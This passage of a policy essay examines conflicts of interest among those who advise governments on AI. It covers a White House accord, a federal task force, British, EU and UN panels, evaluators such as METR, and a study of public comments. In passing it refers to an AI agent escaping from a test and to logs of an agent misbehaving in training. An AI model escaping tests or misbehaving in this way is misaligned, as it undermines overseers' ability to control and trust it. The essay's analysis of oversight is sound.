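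This can happen partly because an ethics official deciding whether to grant a waiver may compare the stake with the adviser's total wealth, so a very rich adviser can keep holdings that would disqualify a professor. An adviser worth $500 million who keeps 2% of it in AI has a $10 million stake. On a National Academies committee, a stake of $15,000 or more could count as a conflict.

Anyone who would bar Amodei from an advisory post because of his shares should also have objected to Sacks's waivers. There was less to object to in Sacks's record, since he had not founded a frontier AI company, but that doesn't address an objection to financial interests.

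#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that leaves the companies to do most of their own oversight. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities with internal teams, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. They have undertaken to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from December.

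The accord describes people the companies will hire as "independent". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". The same week, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who can be fired are poorly placed to be the public's main source of bad news.

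Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, answered this kind of criticism in a television interview that MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises. He said the government would not just wait for the companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors might report to a company's board while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. If Congress made this arrangement law, that would answer much of Robinson's objection.

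#### The task force under Jay Clayton

Kupor was speaking for the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He is a former corporate lawyer and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he later chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm.
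- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and a former Uber executive, is a vice chair.
- Kupor is also a vice chair. He was a managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which he had helped to build since it opened in 2009, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.
- Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

The same four were still in charge on 23 November, when Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) reported that Clayton would also temporarily run the White House cybersecurity office.

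On paper this is close to what Evan Greer wanted, since no AI executive has a seat. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the companies among those the task force will consult, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. But Kupor spent about 16 years at a firm that invests heavily in AI and helps fund the campaign against state AI laws. Federal ethics rules can make him sell his holdings or stay out of particular decisions, but they can't change the views he held as an investor. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Sacks, who has stepped down, and Huang both still advise Trump on AI. The Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply when an executive gives the president his opinion in a private conversation.

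The task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role in overseeing it, so its report should appear in February 2027. Its leaders have already reached one of the main conclusions. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Kupor warned that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries. They may be right, but nobody on the task force is known for the opposite view. The Academies would probably look for someone who holds it. The Advisory Committee Act doesn't require the task force to include such a person, because all four members are federal officials.

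Clayton has no background in the technology industry, so most of the suspicions about Amodei do not apply to him. For the same reason, he depends on others to tell him what the models can do.

So far the task force has given priority to incident reports. At its first meeting it commissioned an assessment of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models, and asked Michael to set up a way for companies to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By 12 November he was describing progress on national reporting standards (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Brad Carson, who wants Congress to regulate AI, had also asked for incident reports, so officials who reject a slowdown have taken up one of the risk advocates' proposals without giving an advocate a seat. But Carson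 wanted reporting to be compulsory, and the task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth was a technology investor who had played a modest part in financing AI, backing dozens of companies including Anthropic. Two months earlier, he had published an essay in the Financial Times warning of the dangers of "God-like AI" and calling for a slower race to build it.

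Hogarth agreed with the science department to sell his personal holdings in companies building the most general models. The sale removed his most direct conflict of interest but not every one, because he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm with other AI investments. His supporters could say that, as an investor, he knew the companies and could recruit their researchers, which he did quickly. Critics could say that he had made up his mind before the government asked him to study the question. Selling his shares did not address that objection, and ministers presumably chose him partly for his views.

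The European Union's AI Act sets up one body for scientific advice and another for companies and other interested groups. The scientific panel helps the European Commission supervise general-purpose models and can alert it to dangerous ones. Its members must be independent of all providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publicly declare their interests. Companies have seats on the advisory forum, alongside small businesses, academics and civil society groups.

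This resembles the cancer agency's division between voting scientists and invited specialists, and it has a similar drawback. Researchers at frontier AI companies have recent inside knowledge that no panel member can have, so the panel depends on the Commission's power to demand documents from the companies. Former employees may join the panel once they are independent of the industry, regardless of what they built there.

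The United Nations relies more on disclosure. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Company employees may serve, but the limit on affiliations prevents a company such as Google from filling the panel with its staff. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments because it objected to the UN having such a role at all, not because of any conflicts of interest among the members.

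The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, gives AI companies a narrower role. Independent experts led by Bengio write it, and a panel nominated by countries advises them. Companies and civil society groups can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies.

Bengio has no AI company to protect, yet his appointment as chair is open to the objection that staff raised against Christiano. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI with money from donors who share his worries. A reader who suspects him of exaggerating can look at the studies his report cites and the disagreements it describes. This safeguard works better for claims about test results than for the decision about which risks deserve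 a chapter.

### Evaluators and campaigners

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would turn a few small non-profits into something like official inspectors. METR, the obvious candidate, began as part of Christiano's non-profit and became independent in 2023 under Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. It relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to models and computing power.

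METR refuses money from the AI companies it evaluates, which removes the usual reason for an auditor to please a client. But it still needs their permission for access, and an evaluator that embarrasses one company may find others less willing to let it in. METR's staff also belong to a small circle. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, is married to Christiano, now an OpenAI director. METR could follow the Academies' rule on spouses by assigning its work on OpenAI to people other than Cotra.

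The harshest attack on METR came from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it regards as government-backed censorship. Its founder, Mike Benz, worked at the State Department in Trump's first term. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the foundation compares AI evaluators to the disinformation specialists who advised social media companies, and warns that the people who define the danger would become its official referees. It adds that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

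An opinion about immigration has no bearing on whether an AI agent escaped from a test. The Foundation for Freedom Online's point about RAND's federal funding is also odd, because such funding would normally suggest that an evaluator is independent of the companies. But the Foundation also observes that investors in AI companies help fund the organisations that assess them. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has supported both Anthropic and Redwood Research. A government that gives evaluators legal powers should make them disclose their donors, and should not send an evaluator into a company if investors in that company or its rivals fund the evaluator.

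Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until December 2023, when he resigned to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. As a trustee, he had no shares in the company but had a duty to it. Before he resigned, RAND had advised the White House on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so his resignation could protect only later advice from such conflicts.

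Dan Hendrycks had a more ordinary conflict of interest. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction and whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. In July 2024 critics pointed out that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and might gain customers if the bill passed. He gave up his equity within weeks and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. He also challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their AI investments, but none is known to have accepted.

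His critics had found a real conflict of interest, and he dealt with it about as well as anyone in the debate. The sale made it hard to say that he supported the bill for money. But it wasn't evidence that the bill was wise, and he was as convinced of the danger after selling as before.

The question of who audits the companies has since come up again in California, where a 2026 law sets up a registry of AI auditors so that outsiders can find out who does this work. But auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to be lenient even if they are registered, so it also matters who chooses and pays them.

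### Who gives regulators evidence

When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can advise it by sending written comments, without being appointed. The agency must consider these comments before it makes a rule final. If companies know far more about AI than everyone else, their comments should be the best documented.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information about AI, then used language models to find every source the comments cited. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. A comment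 of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and nearly ten if it came from a university. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in debates about public health. About half of the business comments contained at least one such citation, but this share did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and nine universities, made 55% of all the self-citations. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their counts show that universities had written 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. However, 64% of the businesses' citations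 to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

The study weakens the claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. It is also in tension with AI companies' common demand that governments wait for better evidence before they regulate. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source, but that doesn't make their evidence good, since a campaigner can cite fifty papers that all support his side. The study's business group also extends well beyond the frontier AI companies, and nobody yet knows whether the citations changed any rule.

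AI companies probably leave their most valuable evidence out of their comments, such as the logs of an agent that misbehaved in training. An agency that wants those logs needs the power to demand them. If it stopped inviting comments from AI companies, it would lose fewer references than it might expect.

### Present stakes and past records

The safeguards in these cases dealt with shares and outside posts much better than with anything an adviser had done or come to believe.

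| Adviser | Safeguard | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Altman as a Senate witness | A senator's question about his equity | A small indirect stake and his job at OpenAI |
| Christiano at the AI Safety Institute | Resignation from Anthropic's trust; federal conflict law | His record, his views and the chance of a later job in the industry |
| Company heads on the Homeland Security board | Some members from outside the industry | All their shares and posts |
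| Sacks at the White House | Partial divestment, then waivers | Hundreds of technology investments |
| Clayton's task force | Federal conflict law | Settled views, with no duty to balance them |
| Hogarth in Britain | Sale of personal holdings | His venture capital firm, his record and his views |
| EU scientific panel | Independence from AI providers; public declarations | Past work for the industry |
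| UN scientific panel | Disclosure; a limit on shared affiliations | Current jobs at AI companies |
| Matheny at RAND | Resignation from Anthropic's trust | Advice that RAND had already given |
| Hendrycks in California | Divestment | His views |

Of these safeguards, only selling the shares removes an adviser's current stake. Disclosure and waivers leave the conflict in place. Recusal is enough for an adviser with one conflicting holding, but a chief executive would have to sit out nearly every item on the agenda.

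A few rules do cover past relationships. Federal ethics regulations normally keep an official out of matters involving a former employer for a year after he leaves, and the Academies ask about relevant relationships over the previous five years. These rules treat past ties as a source of loyalty that fades with time. Amodei could sell all his holdings, wait out the period and then advise the government on Anthropic itself. That would hardly satisfy Kiros, who objected to what he had built.

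Balancing a committee's membership and dividing its members' roles come closer to answering her complaint. Neither changes an adviser's record, but a colleague with a different history can challenge him, and the committee can use his knowledge of how models fail without asking him to design the remedy. Governments have seldom chosen members of AI bodies with this in mind. The Homeland Security board mixed members by industry and cause, not by how well they had judged the AI race.

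Senate confirmation is the one American procedure that lets someone reject a candidate solely for his past actions. Senators can ask about old decisions and failed predictions, and vote no for any reason. But most AI advisers never go through it. Christiano and Sacks did not need the Senate's approval for their posts. The Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief in July 2026, more than two months before Trump put him in charge of AI policy, so it has never voted on him for that role.
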